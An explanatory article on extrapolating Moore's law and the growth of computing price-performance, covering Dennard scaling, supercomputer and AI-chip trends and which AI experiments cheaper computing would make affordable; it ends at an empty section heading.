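# Extrapolating Moore's law: how much computing power future decades may have, and which AI experiments it would make affordable

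## From doubling every two years to a year's work in seconds

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described an early version in 1965. Forecasters have since extrapolated it to estimate how much computing power people will have in later decades. Doubling every two years for fifty years makes 25 doublings, which multiply the starting quantity by about 34 million. If computer speed grew at this rate, a computation that takes a year at the start would take about a second at the end.

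This arithmetic matters to AI researchers because many of the experiments they can describe need more money or computing time than they have. Whether an experiment is too expensive depends on who wants to run it, since a run that a large company finishes in an afternoon may be out of the question for a university group. If computing power keeps growing, such experiments become affordable even if nobody has a new idea. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) called it a trivial prediction that computers would keep getting faster by a factor of roughly 1,000 per decade, and he expected many hard tasks to become easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms".

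That conclusion needs several steps which Moore never took.

### What Moore claimed

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was writing about cost. An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors, resistors and other components. When a circuit has few components, adding more makes each one cheaper, because the silicon and its package cost about the same either way. But a chip with more components is more likely to contain a defect, so the manufacturer throws more chips away, and past a certain point adding components makes each one more expensive. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components.

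In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. He saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant "for at least ten years", and he made no forecast beyond that.

The forecast for 1975 came true, although it was a long extrapolation from very little data. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts four real data points on the original graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component and predates integrated circuits. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview, Moore said that precision had not mattered for his argument that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

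Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then broke this growth down by source. Between 1959 and 1975, the component count of the most complex chips rose about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", as engineers learned to waste less silicon on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, while chips would keep growing and lines would keep getting finer. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to about a doubling every two years "by the end of the decade". This roughly fits his figures, since the factor of 640 from larger chips and finer lines alone amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years over the 16 years.

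Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, gave the law its name, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*. People soon applied the name to other quantities and rates. Brooks lists versions for the switching speed of transistors, the memory on a chip and the capacity of disks. The best-known variant has a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." In a speech reported by eWeek, he attributed that figure to David House, who had overseen several of the microprocessor designs that led up to Intel's Pentium.

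The 1965 and 1975 statements are about the number of components on a chip, not its speed. The 1965 article's only remark on speed is that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area. To forecast computing power, a forecaster has to link it to the number of components. The usual link, given in *Fifty Years of Programming and Moore's Law* (Walker, 2017), is that the number of transistors on a chip has been a good proxy for the computing power that a constant sum of money buys. For decades smaller transistors also switched faster, which strengthened the link, though clock speeds have since stopped rising.

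To fit twice as many components into the same area, engineers have to shrink each one to about 71% of its former width. Brooks calculates that over 25 doublings, the width falls by a factor of 5,793 and the number of components rises by a factor of 33,554,432. Shrinking alone cannot produce the next 25 doublings, because a transistor today occupies a space tens of nanometers across, and dividing that by 5,793 gives a width much smaller than an atom. Anyone who extrapolates computing power for another fifty years is therefore assuming that something besides shrinkage will supply most of the growth.

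### Operations and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers (floating-point is the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part). FLOP measures the size of a computation. FLOP/s, despite the similar name, measures a machine's speed, in floating-point operations per second. A computation's running time is its size in FLOP divided by the machine's speed in FLOP/s.

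Even people who build the machines use "exaflop" loosely. *What Is an Exaflop?*, an explainer from the chip designer NVIDIA, uses the word for a speed of 10^18 operations per second, and a few sentences later calls the same speed an "exaflop/s".

TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the group that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, shows how to calculate a processor's speed. An older Intel processor ran at 1.5 billion clock cycles per second and could complete 4 operations in each, which makes 6 billion FLOP/s. This is a theoretical peak, and most programs run well below it. TOP500 also counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. That restriction matters a great deal for AI, because chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, which means using fewer bits to store each number. NVIDIA rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at 60 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers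 and at about 10^15, roughly 17 times as many, for matrix multiplication in a shorter format. A forecaster who starts from the lower figure and ends with the higher one would overstate hardware progress by about four doublings.

The doubling time of a quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate is the time it takes to double. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so a quantity that doubles every two years grows by an order of magnitude in a little under seven years.

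### Four premises

The claim that a year's computation will shrink to a second rests on four premises.

1. The doubling time stays constant for the whole period. No law of nature holds it constant. Moore told Scientific American that his law had become partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies "have to stay on that curve to remain competitive" and spend accordingly. The choice of a growth rate is the step that tests this premise, along with the record of earlier forecasts and the energy that each operation uses.
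2. The computation stays fixed, with the same number of FLOP at the end as at the start. Researchers often do the opposite and enlarge their experiments as machines improve, while better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a given result requires. Estimating which AI experiments come within reach, and what cheaper computing changes in AI research, puts this premise to work and shows how far it holds.
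3. The budget stays fixed, in inflation-adjusted money. Choosing what to extrapolate tests this one. The speed of the world's largest machine, for instance, also rises when its owner simply spends more.
4. The work speeds up in proportion to operations per second. That fails for serial steps, meaning steps that cannot begin until the one before has finished, since extra processors do nothing for them. Asking why a faster machine may not finish an experiment sooner is the test here.

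Anyone who grants all four can get the rest by arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The growth factor after a given number of years is

growth factor = 2^(years / doubling time)

The same relation, turned round, gives the time that a wanted factor takes:

years needed = doubling time × log2(factor)

Here log2(factor) is the number of doublings needed to reach that factor; for example, log2(8) is 3. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so cutting a year's computation to one second requires a speedup of that factor. This is log2(3.16 × 10^7) = 24.9 doublings, which take just under fifty years at one doubling every two years.

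Authors write this relation in different ways, so readers have to convert before comparing them. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations: the dark side*, gives the running time after a wait of t years as τ × exp(−t/2.17), where τ is the running time today and 2.17 years is the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. Multiplying 2.17 by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a doubling time of 1.5 years, so the formula uses the 18-month version of Moore's law, which Moore disowned. Frenkel adds that the law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

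The second formula also gives a doubling time from two measurements. Walker, who co-founded the software company Autodesk, timed the same optics program on many machines over his career. It took 2,132 seconds on a desktop IBM computer in 1984 and 0.00862 seconds on his laptop in 2017. That is a speedup of about 247,000 in 33 years, or a doubling every 1.8 years, and the laptop cost a fraction of the IBM's price in constant dollars. (Walker quotes a factor of 381,671, but he counts from a slower version in another programming language, so part of that speedup comes from software.) He had staked his company on this kind of growth. He chose applications that were too demanding for his customers' computers and began writing them anyway, expecting affordable machines to catch up by the time the product was ready. Something close to the argument's conclusion has therefore already happened once,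 over a shorter period, for a fixed program on an ordinary budget.

### Fifty years at four rates

The table applies the formulas to fifty years of growth at four doubling times. The last column shows how long it would take before a year's computation could be done in one second.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth factor in 50 years | Time for what is now a year's work | Years until it takes one second |
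|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 59% | 1.1 × 10^10 | 3 milliseconds | 37 |
| 2 years | 41% | 3.4 × 10^7 | 0.9 seconds | 50 |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 1.0 × 10^6 | 30 seconds | 62 |
| 3 years | 26% | 1.0 × 10^5 | 5 minutes | 75 |

Knowledgeable people have proposed each of these rates. Moore gave the two-year figure in 1975. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the industry's cadence was closer to two and a half years, as quoted in *Moore's Law is 50 years old but will it continue?* (Borwein and Bailey, 2015). In the speech that eWeek covered, Moore said he now expected transistor densities to double every three years.

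The top and bottom rows both appear in a single forecast. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Bell and Gray, two computer scientists at Microsoft, looked fifty years ahead to 2047. They thought it "safe to predict" computers at least 100,000 times more powerful than those of 1997, and added that the factor would be 10 billion if growth held at 60% a year. They reached the lower figure by combining a 450-fold increase in transistors per chip by 2010, taken from an industry roadmap, with growth of only 16% a year over the remaining 37 years, rather than by assuming a steady doubling every three years. Because growth factors from successive periods multiply, fast growth followed by a long period of slow growth can give the same total as a constant rate. A forecaster who doubts that the doubling time will hold can likewise split the fifty years into periods and give each its own rate.

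Small differences in the doubling time produce the large spread in the table. Halving the doubling time fits twice as many doublings into the period, which squares the growth factor, from 10^5 in the bottom row to 10^10 in the top one. Compared with a doubling time of 2 years, 2.5 years divides the result by 32, and 1.5 years multiplies it by about 320. Even a 10% error matters. If the forecaster assumes 2 years and the actual doubling time is 2.2, the growth factor is 7 million instead of 34 million. Schmidhuber's thousandfold per decade, a doubling about every year, would come to 10^15 if it lasted for fifty years, and a year's work would then take about 30 nanoseconds.

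The choice of growth rate matters much less over a short horizon. After ten years, the slowest of the four rates gives a factor of 10 and the fastest a factor of 100. The choice also matters less for predicting when machines will reach a given speed than for predicting how fast they will be in a given year. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so in the last column the slowest rate takes twice as long as the fastest, whereas the growth factors differ by five orders of magnitude. The same uncertainty about the rate gives an arrival date between the 2060s and the turn of the century, which one can plan around, but a running time between 3 milliseconds and 5 minutes, which is mostly too wide a range to be useful for planning.

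A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, about the H100's rating at reduced precision, performs 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If performance doubles every two years, as in the two-year row, its successor fifty years later would perform 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP every second and finish the year's work in 0.9 seconds. Real programs run below the peak rate, but the ratio is the same if they reach the same share of the peak on both chips. An experiment that needs a thousand of today's chips for a year would take the single future chip about 16 minutes. It would take three and a half days if the doubling time were three years, and about three seconds if it were one and a half years.

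An experimenter could also use the gain to save money instead of time. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, a computation that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $30 in fifty years and take as long as it does now. This assumption differs from a doubling of chip speed every two years, because the price of chips may also change.

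## Choosing what to extrapolate: clock speed, chips, dollars or the largest machine

People use "computing power" to mean several quantities, including the rate of a processor's clock, the speed of a chip, the time one particular program takes, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the speed of the largest machine anyone has built. All have improved for decades, but the improvement over fifty years ranges from a factor of about ten thousand to about ten billion. A forecaster who picks the wrong quantity can be off by a factor of a million before choosing a growth rate.

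### From a Univac to a laptop

Walker wrote his first program in 1967 on a Univac 1107, which took up half the ground floor of a building and served a university of about 3,000 students. It executed 250,000 simple instructions per second. His 2017 laptop had a clock rate of 3 GHz, or three billion ticks per second, so at one instruction per tick it was 12,000 times as fast. With all eight of its cores (separate processors on one chip) busy, it was 96,000 times as fast. These factors correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 3.0 years, much longer than the two years of Moore's law.

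Clock rate is a poor guide to speed over such a long period, because processors now do more work per tick. Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip processor, ticked 740,000 times per second but executed only 92,000 instructions per second, or about one every eight ticks (González, 2018, *Trends in Processor Architecture*). Later processors complete several instructions per tick. Instructions have also become more powerful. The Univac handled 36-bit numbers and the laptop handles 64-bit ones, which Walker thinks is worth another factor of two to four in scientific work.

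Timing a real program captures all of this. Walker's optics program, which gained a factor of about 247,000 on one processor between 1984 and 2017, gained about 7.9 million on a server with 64 cores. (His own figure for the server is 12,115,113, again counted from the slower version.)

The program became 247,000 times faster in 33 years, while clock rates rose by a factor of only 12,000 in fifty. The IBM's processor ran at 6 MHz, so the faster clock explains a factor of about 500. The other 500 came from getting more done per tick, much of it in floating-point arithmetic. The IBM had no circuits for this and had to build each operation out of many simpler instructions, although the Univac had them in 1967. Adding Intel's 80287 coprocessor, which had these circuits, cut the program's time from 2,132 seconds to 165. Better compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions,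 probably helped a little. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) cites an estimate that compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, which would make a factor of 3.6 over the period.

The 64-core figure measures how much work the whole server does per second, so it does not apply to serial steps. Part of the 7.9 million comes from the server being a bigger machine than the desktop it is compared with.

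These comparisons leave out price. Walker's first personal computer, in 1976, executed 500,000 instructions per second, twice as many as the Univac, although it had only 256 bytes of memory, about a thousandth of the Univac's. Speed had only doubled in nine years, but what one person could afford had changed far more, since a university had needed a room full of cabinets to get half that speed.

### The largest machine

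The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis write that the speed of the world's fastest computers grew by twelve orders of magnitude between 1965 and 2015, doubling about every 1.3 years. Their growth figure looks about a hundred times too high. The fastest machine of 1965, Control Data's 6600, reached about 3 million FLOP/s, and the fastest of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, reached 3.4 × 10^16. Speed therefore grew by ten orders of magnitude, doubling every 1.5 years.

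Twelve orders of magnitude would be about right for 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes the current leader, a Chinese machine that runs at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, some 700 billion times the speed of the 6600. Its 13.79 million cores tick at 1.55 GHz, which works out at about 100 operations per core per tick. The 6600 had one main processor with a 10 MHz clock and averaged about 0.3 floating-point operations per tick. The total growth therefore breaks down as follows:

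| Source of growth | Factor |
|---|---|
| Faster clock | 155 |
| More operations per tick in each core | about 340 |
| More cores on each chip | 304 |
| More processor chips | about 45,000 |

Only the last row concerns the size of the machine, and it overstates how much bigger and costlier supercomputers have become, because the 6600's one processor was a set of cabinets full of separate transistors. Prices are a better guide. A 6600 cost several million dollars, or tens of millions in today's money, while El Capitan, the American machine now in second place, cost about $600 million. Larger budgets thus account for roughly one order of magnitude of the growth since 1965, and better technology for nearly all the rest. Over a few years the proportions can be very different, because a buyer can multiply spending tenfold much faster than engineers can make chips ten times as good.

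Which machine is fastest also depends on the program. LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s when solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. On a benchmark that moves more data for each operation, it reaches 2.2 × 10^16, a hundredth as much. On one that allows lower precision, it reaches 7.9 × 10^18, but El Capitan is about twice as fast as LineShine on that benchmark. A growth rate is therefore meaningful only if both endpoints come from the same benchmark.

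The TOP500 ranking also no longer includes the largest computers. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) counts 27 new machines on the November list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months, a rate at which it would double in eight years. The hardware is going to AI data centers instead. Two of these, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.12 million H100 chips, according to a count by the research company Epoch AI in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). That is almost a thousand times LineShine's speed at the H100's reduced-precision rating of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and about 58 times at its 64-bit rating, the fairer comparison. Both ratings are peak speeds, whereas LineShine's speed was measured, but that difference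 is far too small to explain the gap. Someone who extrapolated from the ranking alone would conclude that the largest machines had almost stopped growing.

These comparisons are easy to get wrong. A blog post, *the singularity* (2025), put a cluster that can train a leading AI model at 50 times El Capitan. The post's own figures for such a run, 2 × 10^26 FLOP over about 100 days, work out to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 13 times El Capitan's 64-bit speed. But AI training uses lower precision, and El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s on the lower-precision benchmark. On that basis, the cluster is only 1.4 times as fast.

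### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, forecasters could afford to be careless about these distinctions, because smaller transistors improved almost everything at once. The explanation comes from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A transistor is a switch that opens or closes depending on the voltage at one of its terminals, the gate. The paper's scaling rules describe what happens if engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltages by the same factor. One generation of chips typically shrinks lengths to 0.7 of their former value, with these results:

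1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls to 0.7, and so does the voltage. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.35.
3. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. The power each transistor uses is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second. That is 0.35 × 1.4, or about half.
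5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each use the same power per unit of area as before.

The new chip has twice the transistors, runs them 1.4 times as fast and gets no hotter. A program written for a single processor runs faster on it without any effort from the programmer.

Chipmakers did not follow these rules exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005). They also roughly doubled the clock rate with each generation, partly by splitting instructions into shorter steps. Together, these choices raised power per unit of area 30-fold. Processor performance grew about 25% a year before the mid-1980s and 52% a year afterwards, according to the textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which attributes the acceleration to better processor designs. By Larus's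 figures, the clock rate rose 1,465-fold and the number of transistors about 65,000-fold between Intel's 8080 of 1974 and its Core 2 Duo of 2006.

The scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. How steeply it grows depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron, and shrinking a transistor changes none of these. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) gives a tenfold increase in leakage for a 100-millivolt drop in the threshold at high operating temperatures. If engineers lower only the supply voltage, the transistor switches more slowly because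 its gate voltage exceeds the threshold by less.

Dennard and his co-authors wrote that high-performance chips had reached this point at the 90-nanometer generation, with supply voltages of about 1 to 1.2 volts. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains another limit: the insulating layer beneath the gate leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick. New materials reduced this leakage but did not change the thermal voltage.

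With a fixed voltage, energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value in each generation, instead of 0.35, so a transistor that switches 1.4 times as often uses as much power as before. Because twice as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per unit of area doubles every generation. Nobody could cool such chips at a reasonable cost, so engineers stopped raising the clock rate.

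Intel canceled its last big single-core project in May 2004, according to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), and Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock rates to 2007. Many in the industry had expected the rise to continue. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the official technology roadmaps set very optimistic clock-rate targets until 2005 and became much more pessimistic in 2007.

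### More processors instead of faster ones

Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to add cores. A slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, and it then uses less energy per operation. As Horowitz and colleagues point out, two units at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed with less power, if the program has enough independent work for both.

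Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that two more generations could put four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power. This assumed that engineers would lower the voltage slightly and solve the remaining problems with small transistors. The chip's total output would grow by a factor of about 5.3, but a program that could use only one processor would run 1.32 times as fast. Under the 1974 rules, the same two generations would have multiplied the chip's output by eight and each processor's speed by two.

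From then on, the speed of one processor and the speed of a whole chip were different quantities with different growth rates. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* reports that Bill Dally of NVIDIA had predicted that single-processor performance would grow by 19% a year, but by 2012 he put the actual figure closer to 5%. At 5% a year, performance doubles every 14 years and grows by a factor of 11 in 50 years, compared with a factor of about a billion at 52% a year, the rate of the best period. LineShine's cores run at about half the clock rate of Walker's 2017 laptop, which shows how little clock rates now matter to the people who build the largest machines.

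AI training suits parallel hardware because it is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, and a chip can compute each entry of the result independently. This is why AI chips kept improving quickly long after gains in the speed of single processors slowed.

### A neural network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy measured the change on a whole AI experiment by rerunning one from 1989, in which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network was tiny by current standards, with 9,760 adjustable parameters, and it was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training went through the images 23 times and adjusted the parameters after each image, for a total of 167,693 adjustments. This took three days on a Sun workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

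Karpathy's rerun approximated the original experiment. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to replace them. He also had to guess some details of the network, and he used a simpler training method. His network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test images, against 102 in 1989, so the two experiments are close enough to compare.

A speedup of about 3,000 in 33 years means speed doubled every 2.9 years, much slower than the doubling every 1.8 years for Walker's optics program. One reason is that Karpathy used only the laptop's ordinary processor. But when he tried an A100, a powerful AI chip, training was slower than on the laptop.

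One pass of an image through the network takes about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, or 128,000 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters typically takes about twice as many operations again, so each image needs roughly 400,000 FLOP and the whole experiment about 6 × 10^10. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle finish the experiment in 64 microseconds. But to reach that speed, the chip has to perform many thousands of operations at the same time, and a single image does not supply enough of them. At full speed, the arithmetic for one image would take less than a nanosecond, while starting a calculation on such a chip takes microseconds. The chip cannot work on the next image in the meantime, because that calculation needs the parameters as adjusted after the previous image.

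Karpathy thought that processing all the training images together would probably give another factor of 100. The total speedup would then be about 300,000, a doubling every 1.8 years, which matches the optics program. He did not test this, and researchers would have to redesign the experiment to get this gain from the hardware. If the network adjusted its parameters only once per pass, 23 passes would give 23 adjustments instead of 167,693, and it would almost certainly need more passes to learn as much.

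Karpathy also tested how much later ideas could have improved the 1989 network. Newer training methods cut the errors from 82 to 32 but nearly quadrupled the training time, so LeCun's workstation would have needed almost 12 days. Karpathy concluded that he would have needed a larger network and a bigger computer to improve much further.

He then imagined someone in 2055 looking back at 2022. If the pattern repeats, networks and datasets will be about ten million times larger, and people will train the best models of 2022 on a personal device in about a minute.

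The second part does not follow for the largest models. Karpathy's one-minute figure assumes that the best models always fit on one person's machine, but they had outgrown it long before 2022. LeCun's network ran on one workstation, whereas the largest training runs of 2022 took more than 10^24 FLOP and used thousands of chips. A device would need a speed of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s to perform 10^24 FLOP in a minute. Even if the personal device of 2022 had been as fast as an H100, which no laptop was, its speed would have to double every 1.4 years until 2055 to reach that. If its speed instead grew at the rate the rerun measured, the job would take about four days in 2055.

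### Matching the quantity to the question

The table compares the measurements, and its last column shows what each would come to over fifty years at its own average rate.

| Quantity | Period | Growth | Doubling time | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate, Univac to laptop | 1967–2017 | 12,000 | 3.7 years | 1.2 × 10^4 |
| The same with eight cores busy | 1967–2017 | 96,000 | 3.0 years | 9.6 × 10^4 |
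| Digit-reading network, unchanged training procedure | 1989–2022 | 2,900 | 2.9 years | 1.7 × 10^5 |
| Optics program, one processor | 1984–2017 | 247,000 | 1.8 years | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| Optics program, 64 cores | 1984–2017 | 7.9 million | 1.4 years | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| World's fastest computer | 1965–2015 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1.5 years | 1.1 × 10^10 |

The single-processor rows should not be carried forward as they stand, since most of their growth dates from before the clock rate stalled.

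For an experimenter with a fixed budget, the quantity to project is price-performance, the number of operations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A university group can use that projection to predict when an experiment that now costs ten million dollars will cost ten thousand. Chip speed and supercomputer speed can't replace it, because a new chip may cost more than the last one and a new supercomputer usually does.

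The largest machine is the right quantity to extrapolate when asking what a government or large company could do once, if it wanted a result badly enough. It is safer to project price-performance and spending separately and then multiply them. Spending can grow faster than technology for a while, but not for fifty years, because it would eventually exceed what any government or company can pay. The forecaster also has to count AI data centers and use the same numerical precision throughout.

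Work that has to proceed one step at a time depends on single-processor speed, and even an unlimited budget helps little. Many experiments combine sequential and parallel work. A simulation of evolution, for example, can test all the individuals of one generation at the same time, but it must identify the survivors before starting the next generation. Price-performance determines when the experimenter can afford the simulation, and single-processor speed sets its minimum running time.

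## Choosing a growth rate

An experimenter who has settled on price-performance still has to pick a growth rate, and published estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's study of graphics chips lists earlier estimates of the doubling time that range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Over fifty years, these two extremes give results that differ by a factor of about four million. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, since a single 2019 analysis produced both the 4.4-year figure, for 32-bit numbers, and a 1.8-year figure, for 16-bit numbers on circuits that multiply and add in one step.

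### Current measurements

The most direct recent measurement comes from Epoch AI, which in 2026 estimated how much computing the average dollar bought. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

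Epoch measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so switching to lower precision does not by itself count as progress.

The growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Between the last two quarters of 2025 it rose by less than 3%. Twelve quarters with one jump are weak evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison in the same study also gives 49% a year. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016.

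*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, 2026) covers 102 data center chips released between 2007 and 2025. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips first designed for graphics that now do most AI computing. Their peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations, every 1.67 years for 32-bit operations and, depending on the type of chip, every 2.05 to 3.79 years for 64-bit operations.

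The chips' release prices also rose 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance, at 41% a year for 16-bit operations and 31% for 32-bit. Among the fastest chips of each year, 16-bit speed rose 69% a year and price rose 23%, so speed per dollar rose about 38% a year. These chips also did 55% more 16-bit operations per watt each year, although energy has its own limits.

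Performance per dollar has grown at a similar rate for whole machines. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 32% more performance than the year before.

| Measurement of performance per dollar | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
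| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold, adjusted for bits | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA chips, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in AI research, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs of all kinds, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 16-bit | to 2025 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA chips, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |

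Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so their rates are a few percentage points too low to compare directly with Epoch's. Epoch's 49% rate would be 45% in nominal dollars.

The same percentage can also describe two different growth rates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the fall in hardware costs at 30% a year, while an announcement of Epoch AI's hardware database describes leading chips as becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. If the cost of a computation falls by 30%, a dollar buys 43% more of it. Someone who treats the two rates as equal will be off by a factor of 2.6 after ten years.

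### Why the rates differ

Epoch's earlier study gave every GPU model equal weight, including many that few people use for AI. It put the doubling time at about 2.5 years and called anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. Epoch's newer figure of 1.7 years falls outside that range, partly because it covers a different period and partly because it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The newer figure describes the hardware that companies buy, but it rests on three years of data, compared with fifteen for the older one.

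Specialized circuits cause a larger disagreement. Since 2017, NVIDIA's data center chips have contained tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in a single step. Epoch's older analyses tracked ordinary circuits and tensor cores separately. One of them, Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues used whichever circuits were fastest on each chip, because silicon used for one kind is unavailable for the other, and arrived at 62%.

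That choice is right for describing what AI companies got from their chips, but in a forecast it makes the trend line include a roughly tenfold jump that came from introducing 16-bit circuits and tensor cores. The MIT series also contains hidden reductions in precision. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. From 2020, their 32-bit series counts a format called TF32, which multiplies numbers using only 19 bits.

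The MIT and Epoch estimates disagree much less when chip speed is divided by price. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 11 at 16 bits, and from 23 to 1 at 32 bits. Much of the extra speed in the MIT data came from more expensive chips.

Epoch's 49% also depends on precision, even though Epoch adjusts for bits. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Most chips run twice as fast when their numbers have half as many bits, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the GPU in the GB300, runs 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Its bit-adjusted score is therefore about 1.55 times as high at 4 bits, and Epoch evidently uses the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, a dollar spent on a GB300 would buy about 1.5 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100, instead of 2.33 times, and slightly less than a dollar spent on the older GB200.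 Refitting Epoch's data with this one change lowers the trend from 49% a year to about 40%.

Google's and Amazon's chips also make the average look too favorable. The two companies have their chips made for their own data centers, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as one spent on an H100 at the end of 2025. A university that rents the same chip also pays Google's margin, so it gets less performance per dollar.

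The studies also differ in which costs they count. Epoch AI's older method added a share of the server's cost to the price of each chip, whereas the 2026 study counts only the chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* likewise leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. If these costs fall more slowly than the price of chip performance, so will the cost of a complete experiment.

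All these studies except the supercomputer one rely on peak ratings, and performance on real work can improve at a different rate. According to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The gap could close again once designers have tuned chips and software for running agents, so adding the extra growth to a long-run rate would be risky.

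People who need high precision have done much worse than any of these averages. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because the company gave the space to AI circuits. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64 bits. Plans for physics simulations therefore need a separate growth trend and perhaps a different chip supplier.

### Where the gains came from

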